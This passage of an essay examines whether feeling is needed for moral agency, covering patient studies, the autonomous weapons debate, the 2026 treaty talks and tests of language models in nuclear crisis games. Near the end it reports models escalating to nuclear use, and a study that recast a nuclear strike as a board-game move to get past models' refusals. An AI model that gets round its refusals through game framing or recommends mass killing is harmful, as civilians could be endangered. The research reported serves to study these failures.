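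Damage to the hippocampus, which people need for memory and for imagining scenes, has the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage approved of sacrificing one person to save others less often than healthy people did, and showed more emotional arousal. The patients may have found it hard to picture the people they could have saved, and strong feeling does not help people whom the decision-maker can't imagine.

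The age at which the damage occurred also matters for the claim that people learn what is wrong through feeling. Koenigs's patients had decades of ordinary emotional life before their injuries. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had behaved badly since childhood and showed little remorse, and unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems. Two cases are limited evidence, and early damage may disrupt other kinds of learning too. But the cases suggest that Koenigs's patients may have kept their moral knowledge only because they had acquired it while their emotions still worked.

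### Autism and concern for reasons

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett thought that autism cast doubt on the usual explanation of psychopathy. If psychopaths are amoral because they lack empathy, and autistic people lack empathy too, then autistic people should also be amoral, but they are not. In *Autism, Empathy, and Moral Agency* (2002), Kennett argues that the moral thinking of autistic people who speak fluently and have no intellectual disability supports Kant's account of morality over David Hume's, which is based on sympathy. On her view, a moral agent fundamentally needs a concern to act for good reasons. Kant's grieving man has this concern when he helps people whose troubles no longer move him.

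This concern can help someone make up for difficulty in reading other people. For example, a medic who often misses pain in people's faces could make a habit of asking every patient about it. The medic might then do better than a colleague who trusts her instincts and overlooks patients who suffer quietly.

But the premise that autistic people lack empathy was too crude. Blair (2005) divides empathy into three parts, which are working out what others think or feel, copying their expressions and movements, and responding emotionally to what they feel. He found that autistic people have difficulty with the first two but less clearly with the third. Psychopaths show the reverse pattern, and can often tell that someone is frightened without being moved by it.

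Later research weakened the premise further. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and colleagues scanned autistic and non-autistic adults while someone close to them received painful stimulation. The strength of the brain's response varied with alexithymia (difficulty identifying one's own emotions), not with autism. Alexithymia is more common among autistic people, but many do not have it. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. Researchers have usually counted only the autistic person's failures.

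If many autistic people are moved by others' suffering, their conscientiousness may come partly from sympathy, and it is no longer clear evidence for Kant over Hume. Autistic people also differ greatly from one another, so a single account of their moral thinking is unlikely to fit them all. Kennett's argument still gives good reason to think that someone can be a conscientious moral agent without quickly sensing what others feel, but it does not establish that someone can be one without caring about others.

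### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are born unable to feel physical pain and may break a bone without noticing. Véliz holds that a moral agent must know from experience what pain is, so these patients seem to offer a direct test of her view.

In 2006 the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied patients who had never felt pain. They showed them film clips of painful injuries in which the victims made no sound and their faces were not visible. The patients rated the pain lower than other people did and found the clips less unpleasant, but they judged pain from people's faces about as well as anyone else. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher estimates of others' pain, a link that did not appear in the comparison group. It seems that people who have never felt pain have to rely on empathy to recognise that an injury hurts,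 whereas those who can remember pain do not need much of it.

A drone operator may see a wounded man on camera without seeing his expression or hearing his cries. An operator who had never felt pain would be most likely to underestimate his suffering in these conditions, unless she had unusual empathy or had learned how much such wounds hurt.

Danziger later studied the patients' brains. *Walking a fine line* reports that seeing someone in pain activated two regions, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, in both patients and comparison participants. These regions are also active when people feel pain themselves. But *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* notes that the patients used additional areas at the front of the brain, perhaps to work out what the other person was going through. The shared regions may respond to anything that seems important,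 not just pain.

Although these patients work out what others suffer, they still feel distress at pictures of injured bodies, according to *Pain suffering and the self*, possibly because they think about that suffering. They arrive at the feeling in another way, so they are not examples of people who manage without it.

This other way may take years to develop. In the hypnosis study, healthy people's brains responded less to pain in others when their own sense of pain was dulled. These participants had no time to adapt, whereas people who have lacked pain since birth have had a lifetime to learn from other people's faces and words.

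The patients are evidence against the view that a person must have felt physical pain to care about it in others. They are weaker evidence against Véliz, who does not require a moral agent to have felt every kind of pain. The patients have known grief and fear, and can use these to understand what it is like to find something unbearable.

### What carries over to machines

All these people have other feelings to draw on, and bodies that can be harmed. They also grew up among people who praised them, scolded them and told them when something hurt. They show that a person can sometimes make up for the loss of one part of the emotional response. It does not follow that a machine could make up for having no feeling at all, and no human case resembles such a machine.

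A machine without empathy would not necessarily behave like a psychopath either. A psychopath wants things for himself, such as money, status or excitement, and often acts on impulse to get them. He hurts people because they are in his way or have made him angry. A machine that feels nothing does not enjoy power or lose its temper. If its makers have given it a reliable rule against firing on the wounded, it has no grudge that could lead it to break the rule.

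A machine can still have an objective that works like a drive. If engineers reward a weapon for every fighter it hits and give it no reason to spare the wounded, it may fire on the man the boy is carrying as readily as a soldier who hated him would. They could fix this by changing the objective or adding a limit, which is easier than changing a psychopath's character, provided someone notices the problem before the weapon is used.

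Simple autonomous weapons also tend to fail at an earlier step than psychopaths, who can usually tell that they are hurting someone and that others would call it wrong. A weapon that fires at a heat signature cannot distinguish a boy from any other source of heat. Artificial empathy, which some researchers propose for machines, would not help if the weapon could not detect that a boy was there.

A machine that did recognise people and reasoned from explicit rules might be more like Koenigs's patients. It could refuse to commit obvious atrocities and still accept a killing too readily whenever someone told it that it would save more lives. Its designers would have to decide in advance how much weight to give most people's reluctance to kill, and whether a commander's estimate of the lives saved should override it.

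## The dispute over weapons that feel nothing

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks a robot could obey the law of war better than soldiers do, partly because it would have no feelings. Fear, anger and the wish for revenge lead soldiers to kill people they should have spared. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Arkin cites the US Army's 2006 survey of troops in Iraq, in which angry soldiers reported mistreating civilians more often than calm ones did.

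### A robot without fear or anger

Arkin's argument relies on fear as much as on anger. Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint without slowing down. The driver may be carrying a bomb, or he may not have seen the sign. A soldier who waits to find out could die, so fear may make him fire too soon. A robot could wait, because the army would lose only a machine if the car exploded.

Arkin also expects robots to avoid the human mistake of fitting new information to existing beliefs under stress. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's instruments showed the plane climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

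In Arkin's design, software checks every proposed strike against the law and blocks illegal ones. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller writes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that Arkin would store the basic rules permanently and require two-key permission to change them. Arkin has also designed a model of guilt for such robots. He expects them to be imperfect but better than soldiers in some situations, and he has supported a moratorium until they are.

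The survey gives Arkin some support. But most civilians whom armies kill by mistake are not killed out of anger. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another of 50% for Afghanistan. Frightened soldiers probably misidentify people more often, so removing fear might prevent some of these deaths. Preventing the rest depends on how well the robot can recognise civilians, whether or not it feels anything.

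### Crimes that are policy

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, replies that many war crimes result from policy rather than passion. If a government decides to starve a town or shoot all its men, calmer troops will not prevent it. A robot would not get angry, but it would also carry out the policy without being sickened by it.

After the shootings at Józefów, the authorities had to make the killing easier on the policemen, which they would not have needed to do with robots. The policemen's revulsion saved nobody in Józefów, so its absence might have made no difference there. But a government that needs thousands of people to commit a crime risks some of them refusing, warning the victims or testifying later. That risk would be smaller if machines did the killing, because fewer people would be involved.

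Heller thinks engineers could build in a form of refusal by making the weapon unable to attack anyone it had classed as a civilian, even under orders. He adds that soldiers ordered to attack civilians seem far more likely to obey than to refuse. Such a lock might have stopped Captain Medina's men at My Lai, since a captain could not have rewritten the software. It would not stop a government that held both of Arkin's keys, or one that set the weapon to class every man in a district as a fighter. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns allowed for this in a 2013 report to the United Nations, which Heller quotes, writing that robots would not torture civilians "unless specifically programmed to do so".

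### Killing without passion

Glover thought coldness was more dangerous than rage, and Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, apply his point to autonomous weapons. They argue that some of the worst killing in modern history was calm and systematic. During the Boer War, British troops swept the South African countryside in drives organised like a sporting shoot, counted a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and cleared out women and children. In the Nazi camps, a coloured triangle on each prisoner's uniform showed the prisoner's category.

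Their most useful example is Vietnam, where the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to manage the war by numbers, as he had managed the Ford Motor Company. The main number was the body count, so soldiers were rewarded for killing, and many of them treated anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a possible enemy. An American medic later said that the count had wrecked the soldiers' values.

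Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described how people lose their inhibitions about killing: someone in authority approves it, it becomes routine, and the victims stop seeming human. They think autonomous weapons would encourage all three. Officers would defer to a computer they did not understand, their work would shrink to a procedure, and the people they killed would appear to them as data. Something like this happened in the American drone programme, where an intelligence source said that analysts stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector".

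The article opens with a letter that the philosopher Günther Anders wrote in June 1959 to Claude Eatherly, a former American pilot. Eatherly had played a minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima and felt such guilt that he became a psychiatric patient. Anders told him that technology had made it possible to use people "like screws in a machine", in actions whose effects they could not imagine and would not approve of if they could. This is a problem for anyone who relies on horror to restrain people, because people can only be horrified by what they see or imagine. An officer who releases a hundred weapons over a city will not know whom they will kill, and so cannot picture the victims.

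Renic and Schwarz say that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide. Their examples are also limited because people with ordinary feelings did all this killing. The examples therefore show that feeling can fail to stop a system of killing at least as clearly as they show the danger of removing feeling. Part of the problem in Vietnam was the goal of a high body count. Engineers could remove the incentive to inflate the count by penalising a weapon for every doubtful death. If they rewarded it for hits instead, they would recreate the incentive McNamara's soldiers had, and no medic would be there to object. The argument is more convincing about the officers who remain, since autonomous weapons might leave them with less to see and less reason to feel responsible.

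### Whether a machine may decide who dies

Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), calls soldiers' compliance with the law of war "appallingly low" and accepts Arkin's view that machines might improve on it. But he separates the question of whether machines can choose targets properly from whether they should have power over life and death at all. He thinks they should not have that power, even if they choose targets better than people do.

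Heyns argues that a person must consider whether each use of deadly force is necessary. He compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty. Many lawyers think a legislature violates the right to life if it orders the execution of everyone guilty of a certain crime, because a judge should consider each case. Someone who programs a weapon to kill whoever fits a profile also decides in advance to kill people he knows nothing about.

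The comparison is imperfect, because a judge hears evidence about the defendant, while a soldier who fires at a distant enemy knows almost nothing about that person. Heyns allows for this by saying that someone must deliberate at some point before an attack, though not necessarily before each shot. But this requirement could also permit a commander to send an autonomous weapon after a particular enemy unit, provided he had thought carefully about it first.

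Heyns's second argument concerns the person about to be killed by a machine. In a passage that Renic and Schwarz quote, he writes that this person has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". A wounded man facing a soldier can beg for his life, and the soldier can hear him, even if he then shoots him anyway.

Heller points out that nobody can plead with a bomb dropped from 25,000 feet, or tell whether a person or a program aimed it. He also doubts that a human killer is always preferable. He quotes the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests that a victim might suffer more from knowing that his killer could take pity on him and won't. A machine would not kill anyone out of racial hatred, and an accurate one might kill instantly where a soldier's poor shot would leave a man to bleed to death.

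Heller shows that Heyns's objection applies to much of ordinary warfare. This does not refute the objection, because bombing from high altitude may wrong people in the same way, but it makes banning autonomous weapons while keeping bombers harder to justify.

Only the second of Heyns's arguments depends on feeling. An officer as cold as Kant's grieving man could satisfy the first by deliberating about every strike. In the second, the wounded man pleads with someone who might be moved.

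### The freedom to spare a lawful target

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons because the law of war permits soldiers to kill lawful targets but never obliges them to. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the weapons obey the law at least as well as soldiers do. Such a weapon might still attack every lawful target it found, including someone like the man Orwell chose not to shoot, who was holding up his trousers as he ran.

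The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argued in 2018 that robots cannot choose not to shoot. A soldier can put down his gun because he pities the "poor sod" in front of him, and Leveringhaus thinks people need to keep this freedom to stay human in war. Heyns makes a similar point about attacks that would be lawful but terrible, where something holds a person back.

Shany and Shereshevsky care less about a soldier's pity than about his ability to choose. In their view, he might hold his fire from compassion, on principle or on a whim, and as long as he can, nobody's death is certain in advance. They think this matters to the dignity of both men, because the soldier remains more than a part in a machine and his enemy can still hope to be spared.

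But engineers could provide uncertainty by making the weapon spare one lawful target in twenty at random. Its victims could hope, and nobody could predict who would live, yet few people would call the weapon humane. People admire Orwell because he saw a fellow creature, and would admire him less if he had tossed a coin. Leveringhaus's version of the argument is more persuasive because it includes a reason for sparing the man.

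Heller replies that mercy can do harm. He cites an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer, in which British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War saw a German enjoying the spring day, unaware that he was exposed to their fire. They scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the German could now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German might later have shot prisoners or murdered Jews. If enough soldiers spared the enemy, their side would lose, which would be bad if it was defending itself against an aggressor. Leveringhaus accepts part of this, and says that pity may be out of place towards a militia about to commit a massacre.

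Heller also argues that mercy is too rare to matter much, citing figures from Vietnam that suggest about 90% of soldiers fired at the enemy. But if mercy is that rare, it can't harm an army much either. The figures also don't show why the other soldiers didn't fire. They could have been afraid or had jammed rifles.

Commanders could build some mercy into a weapon, for instance by forbidding it to attack sleeping soldiers. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that a weapon that imitated human restraint would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that any government plans to make one. They also admit that saving enough lives could outweigh their objection. A fixed rule of mercy also has a practical problem, because the enemy can learn it and exploit it. If a weapon never fired at men holding up their trousers, soldiers would soon do this to cross open ground safely.

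### Heller's exchange with his critics

Schwarz and Renic also replied directly to Heller's article, and Heller answered them in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). They disagreed first about what to compare. Heller had accused critics of imagining a soldier who sees accurately, thinks clearly and controls his anger. Real soldiers, he argued, are tired and frightened, and tend to see what they expect to see. Schwarz and Renic replied that critics already know this, and that Heller himself compares real people with an imaginary machine.

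They have a point about some of his evidence. One figure, 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects, came from a company's advertising. Another, nearly 95%, came from a promotional video for a scanner that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Even if such a figure held in war, it could mislead. Suppose a scanner gives the right answer for 95% of armed people and 95% of unarmed people, and it scans a crowd of 1,000 in which 10 are armed. It will flag 9 or 10 of the armed people, but also about 50 of the 990 unarmed people, so roughly five out of every six people it flags will be unarmed.

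Heller accepts that companies exaggerate. He says he is claiming only that a government may use an autonomous weapon in situations where the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and that the government has to show this. He thinks weapons may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in crowded cities. The test is reasonable, though a government at war may not judge its own weapons strictly.

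The next disagreement is about the law. Heller argues that the main rules depend on visible facts, because soldiers could not follow them otherwise. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting, and he has not surrendered until he does something like raising his hands. Recognising raised hands is more like recognising an object than reading a mind, which people do badly. Schwarz and Renic think this preserves the letter of the law at the expense of its spirit. They also report that computers still have trouble recognising human actions, particularly violent ones, when the light is poor or the angle unfamiliar. Heller concedes that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

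The drone operator's case is partly like this. A camera might show that the wounded man has dropped his rifle. It is less likely to show whether the boy is taking him home or helping him back to a machine gun. The operator's horror might make her look again, but she cannot know from it where the boy is taking him either.

Schwarz and Renic also say it matters that machines have no conception of "the horrors of a violent death". Heller asks why this would make war more violent, a question they had not answered directly. One possible answer is that horrified soldiers sometimes refuse to kill, or report what they have seen, as Thompson did. But in Iraq, soldiers who had seen the most horrifying things were more likely to mistreat civilians. The evidence from soldiers does not show which effect is larger.

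In his 2023 article, Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they would make it easier for democracies to go to war, because fewer of their own soldiers would die. If the weapons also killed fewer civilians, voters would have even less reason to object, as Moyn argues about wars fought more humanely. Autonomous weapons could therefore make each war less deadly but cause more deaths overall by making wars more frequent. Heller says that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, which is true, but that does not make autonomous weapons harmless.

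His question also assumes that horror is valuable only if it reduces violence. Someone who accepts the constitutive claim, that feeling is part of a good response, can object to unfeeling weapons without showing that they would kill more people. Heller finds this position troubling because those who hold it would reject a weapon even if that meant more dead civilians. He admits that argument cannot settle the matter, since people either accept the position's premises or don't.

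### Two imaginary armies

To see where the two sides differ, suppose two armies fight the same campaign, and each has the chance to lawfully kill 1,000 enemy soldiers. One army uses machines that rarely break the law and never show mercy. The other uses people, who break the law more often but sometimes show mercy.

| | Machine army | Human army |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets killed | 1,000 | 950 |
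| Lawful targets spared | 0 | 50 |
| Civilians killed unlawfully | 10 | 40 |
| Total killed | 1,010 | 990 |

The human army kills 30 more civilians than the machine army but 50 fewer soldiers, so it kills 20 fewer people altogether. It does better if every death counts equally, but worse if a civilian's death counts for more than about 1.7 times a soldier's. The law of war protects civilians much more than soldiers, which favours the machines. But many soldiers are conscripts who had no more say in the war than the civilians did.

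The comparison depends partly on facts, such as what the 50 spared men do next. If they go on to kill 20 people in total, the two totals are equal. If some of them desert or later spare someone, the human army's lead grows. The comparison also depends on how the machines would behave under a worse government. The figure of 10 assumes that someone wants them to obey the law. If their government ordered a massacre, that figure could rise into the thousands, though Józefów suggests that the human army's figure might rise nearly as far.

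The way the civilians died may matter too. Suppose the machines killed all 10 by mistake, while angry soldiers murdered 30 of their 40. The many people who think murder is worse than a fatal mistake would then have a further reason to prefer the machines. More data would not resolve their disagreement with a supporter of Leveringhaus, who might reply that the 50 spared men show something of value in the human army that counting lives leaves out.

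An army could also combine the two by giving soldiers weapons that will not fire at anyone the software classes as protected, while leaving the soldiers free to refuse to shoot. Since either the software or the soldier could prevent a shot, such an army might kill 10 civilians or fewer and still spare the 50 men. It would be slower than the machine army and would put its own soldiers in danger. Its soldiers might also come to trust the software too much and stop checking targets themselves. The lawyer Marta Bo, whom Heller was also answering, says that many governments intend to combine people and machines, so comparing soldiers with robots misses much of what armies are doing.

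### Whether public aversion is evidence

Most people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reported nine studies in which participants objected to machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. They seemed to object partly because they believed machines can neither fully think nor feel. Their objection weakened when the machine only gave advice, or when they thought the machine had more expertise or capacity for experience, but it was hard to remove.

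A newer study suggests that people object to the machine more than to its judgements. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults short explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong, some written by people and others by the language model GPT-4. When participants did not know who had written each explanation, they rated the model's as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. However, they were only reading about moral questions, and no one's life depended on what the model wrote.

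Opposition to autonomous weapons also depends on what people expect to gain. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans were much more willing to use them if doing so would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries were developing them too.

Campaigners who rely on the Martens clause sometimes cite public opposition as proof that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience. But most respondents in Sagan and Valentino's survey would have approved of a nuclear strike on a city. If their approval did not make the strike right, majority opposition to a weapon can't by itself show that it is wrong.

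The aversion may still be evidence if it responds to something that matters. Bigman and Gray's participants objected even though they knew the outcome was good. They may have been prejudiced against an unfamiliar technology, or they may have thought that a life-and-death decision calls for someone who understands what death is. If the second explanation is right, their aversion expresses Heyns's argument and is only as strong as that argument. A democracy also has some reason not to use a weapon that most of its citizens find abhorrent, even if they can't say exactly why.

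### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had agreed on some elements of a possible set of rules before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). They had not agreed whether the rules should be binding.

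Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections forced several meetings to be cancelled during the week.

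After overnight talks, the delegates agreed on 21 November to spend two more years on the problem. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group will develop an international instrument and recommend whether to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC said governments had missed an opportunity.

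The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has similar aims. A ban on targeting people would satisfy Heyns and Leveringhaus, whose objections do not depend on how accurate the weapons are. Heller would permit any weapon that complied with existing law at least as well as soldiers do.

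A weaker rule might require only that a person approve each attack. That person could feel horror, but the rule could not ensure that she had time to feel it. Schwarz and Renic cite a report on an American targeting system whose users could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each.

Supporters of a treaty could try to negotiate one outside this convention, as campaigners against landmines did when they gave up on it and went to Ottawa. In October 2026, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority can pass a resolution, backed a call for negotiations. But a treaty negotiated outside the convention might, like the landmine treaty, lack the United States, Russia and China.

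## How present AI systems behave when the subject is killing

Engineers can give a machine some of the functions of an emotion without claiming that the machine feels it. Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, tried this with guilt. Their simulated robot stores a number called guilt, which rises when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted. As the number rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive.

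### A number for guilt

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes a simulated mission in which a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit. The robot predicts that the bomb will kill no civilians and do no serious damage to buildings, but it kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The robot then multiplies each kind of damage by a weight and adds up the results.

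| Damage | Amount | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Civilian deaths beyond what the target justified | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Damage to buildings beyond what the target justified | 1 | 25 | 25 |

In the last two rows, the amount is a rough measure of how far off the prediction was. The points total 77, which the robot multiplies by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance. Its guilt rises by 57.75, enough to disable its bombs but not its missiles or its gun. If it then made an identical mistake with a missile, the total would reach 115.5. The maximum is 100, so the robot would lose all its weapons until people had reviewed the mission. Guilt never falls during a mission, though an operator can override the weapons lock. Arkin and colleagues chose all these numbers arbitrarily to show how the method works.

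A person who feels remorse usually recognises that she did harm, feels bad about it, wants to make amends and acts differently afterwards. The robot copies the recognition and the change in behaviour. It does not apologise or make amends, and Arkin and colleagues state that it has no internal sense of guilt. They also planned for it to review each mission afterwards, work out what had gone wrong and add new prohibitions, but they had not built that part.

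The robot also measures harm in an odd way. When it checks itself, it adds guilt only if the damage exceeds what it predicted. If it had correctly predicted that 20 civilians would die, their deaths would add nothing unless an operator criticised it. Yet a soldier who shot 20 villagers as planned would have far more reason for remorse than one who killed two by mistake. The guilt added also depends on the importance of the mission. The strike that adds 57.75 points on a mission of medium importance would add only 38.5 on a vital one, even if it killed the same two people.

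In another simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and Arkin's legal-checking software blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. A person who held back would more likely have been thinking of the mourners. That rule would not have protected the soldiers if the funeral had been in a field.

Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot that strictly obeys the law of war shows compassion, because the law already protects civilians and the wounded. But that compassion would extend only to people the law protects, which did not include the enemy soldier Orwell chose not to shoot because he was running while holding up his trousers. In a short note, *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to add compassion and remorse to robots, but to ones that look after children and the elderly.

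### Making a machine vulnerable

In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues propose a way to develop artificial empathy that starts from vulnerability. One of them, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, had already suggested with Kingson Man that engineers could build soft-bodied robots that monitor and protect their own condition. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that such a robot would need to understand its own internal state before it could recognise a threat to itself.

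An article from USC Dornsife, part of Damasio's university, compares present AI systems to sociopaths and argues that the systems are worse in one respect, because a human sociopath fears what might happen to himself. A language model trained to predict people's emotions and act out sympathy still has nothing to lose. The hope is that a machine that could be harmed might come to treat harm to others as it treats harm to itself.

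This would give up the advantage Arkin claims for robots. A robot that protected its own body might shoot first at a checkpoint, as a frightened soldier does. Vulnerability also doesn't guarantee empathy, since psychopaths can be hurt and still not care whether others are. And if the machine really did suffer, armies would be sending into battle something that could be wronged.

### Language models in nuclear crises

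Language models learn from human writing and further training, not from a programmed guilt formula, so researchers have to test them to find out how they behave. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* quotes the reasoning of one version of GPT-4: "We have it! Let's use it."

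In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time from a list that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne reports that a side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for the battlefield) in 95% of the games. The announcement from King's College London instead gives 95% as the share of games with nuclear threats. The list included eight ways to yield to the other side, and no model ever chose one.

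All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a smaller attack, and a random accident Payne had built into the game escalated it to all-out war.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. But Payne attached the deadlines to particular scenarios, such as a fight for a regime's survival, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

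In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) writes that the models showed "little sense of horror or revulsion", although he had reminded them what nuclear war would do. He suggests that people may avoid nuclear weapons partly because they are afraid and have seen images of Hiroshima, while a model reasons about nuclear war in the abstract. He also acknowledges that human restraint may be weaker than it looks, since it has lasted only 80 years.

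The lack of horror in the models' reasoning is weak evidence that nothing in them works like horror. Payne had cast them as national leaders and asked them for strategy, and generals seldom mention horror in their memos either. Some of the models' behaviour also came from the roles he gave them. Gemini called its unpredictability a tool, but Payne's instructions had described one of the leaders as unpredictable. GPT-5.2 never expressed revulsion, yet even when it used nuclear weapons it tried to confine them to military targets and avoid cities, as a person might out of horror.

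Payne's game had no human players. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed. Ordinary people may be less restrained than experts, since many of the Americans in Sagan and Valentino's survey preferred a nuclear strike to a ground war.

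Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They described 76 crises to eight models and asked each to recommend one of five responses. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, though the models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and both sides chose on each turn, so a typical game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 53% of games would have none (0.98^31), and nuclear weapons would still be used in almost half. The rest of the gap may come from the task, since Payne's models were playing to win against an opponent, while Jensen's gave a single piece of advice.

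The advice was also unreliable. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in a different order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and not in others. An officer who asked once would not know whether she had received the model's usual answer. The models also recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies, and without answers from human experts nobody can say which rate is closer to good judgement.

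### Asking in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests a case closer to an atrocity. A model advises a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so launching them would destroy its rival and win the contest with no risk of retaliation. The instructions mention neither civilians nor morality. In one version, Alpha is already winning by a wide margin, and the attack would gain it almost nothing.

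Touchent gave nine models the same instructions in four languages and ran each version 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched far less often in Japanese than in English, except when Alpha was losing.

| Alpha's position | Launches in English | Launches in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Already winning | 40% | 0% |

Most of the other models did not show this restraint. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in at least 87% of runs even when Alpha was already winning, regardless of language. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in English only when Alpha was losing.

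Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launches show that calling a massacre a game can be enough to get round a refusal. They do not show that these models would recommend a real attack, since people also destroy cities in strategy games without qualms.

When Claude Sonnet held back, it often gave moral reasons that the instructions had not suggested. In one Japanese run, it wrote that there was no reason to accept the "moral cost" of a launch. In 13 of the 30 English runs where Alpha was already winning, the model used words such as "genocide" or "civilians". It launched in one of those 13 runs and in 11 of the other 17. Touchent can't tell whether the moral reasoning caused the restraint, because the model produced its reasoning and its decision together, and he drew up the list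 of moral words after reading the answers.

He thinks the effect depends on the language in which the model reasons. When he told Claude Sonnet to reason in English about the case where Alpha was winning, it launched in 93% of runs. When he kept the question in English but told it to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37%. It had launched in 40% with no instruction about reasoning, so the English instruction may have raised the launch rate, and the Japanese one may have had little effect by itself. Adding one sentence about language changed the launch rate more than many real differences between attacks might.

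Touchent attributes the Japanese results to the way Japanese writing describes nuclear weapons, which is largely through their victims. A single Japanese prefix marks a person, a piano or a streetcar as having been through the atomic bomb, while English needs a phrase. He can't inspect the models' training data, and none of the models mentioned Hiroshima. But if he is right, Claude's restraint came partly from people who were horrified by the bomb and wrote about it. The model would be using their horror without having to feel any, much as a reader of *A Confession* can learn from Tolstoy's horror.

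### Refusing unlawful requests

Language models usually refuse requests that are openly criminal. In 2025 Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 requests for help in breaking the law of war, such as advice on attacking civilians or using banned weapons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests, and the best, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, refused more than 98%. A model with a 90% refusal rate still helps with about 32 of the 322 requests, and at 98% it helps with about 6.

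Some models refused in a few words, while others explained which rule the attack would break. Such an explanation is part of what Semler expects from an agent without consciousness. But it doesn't show that the model refused because of the rule, since training may have taught the model to refuse first and then justify it in legal language.

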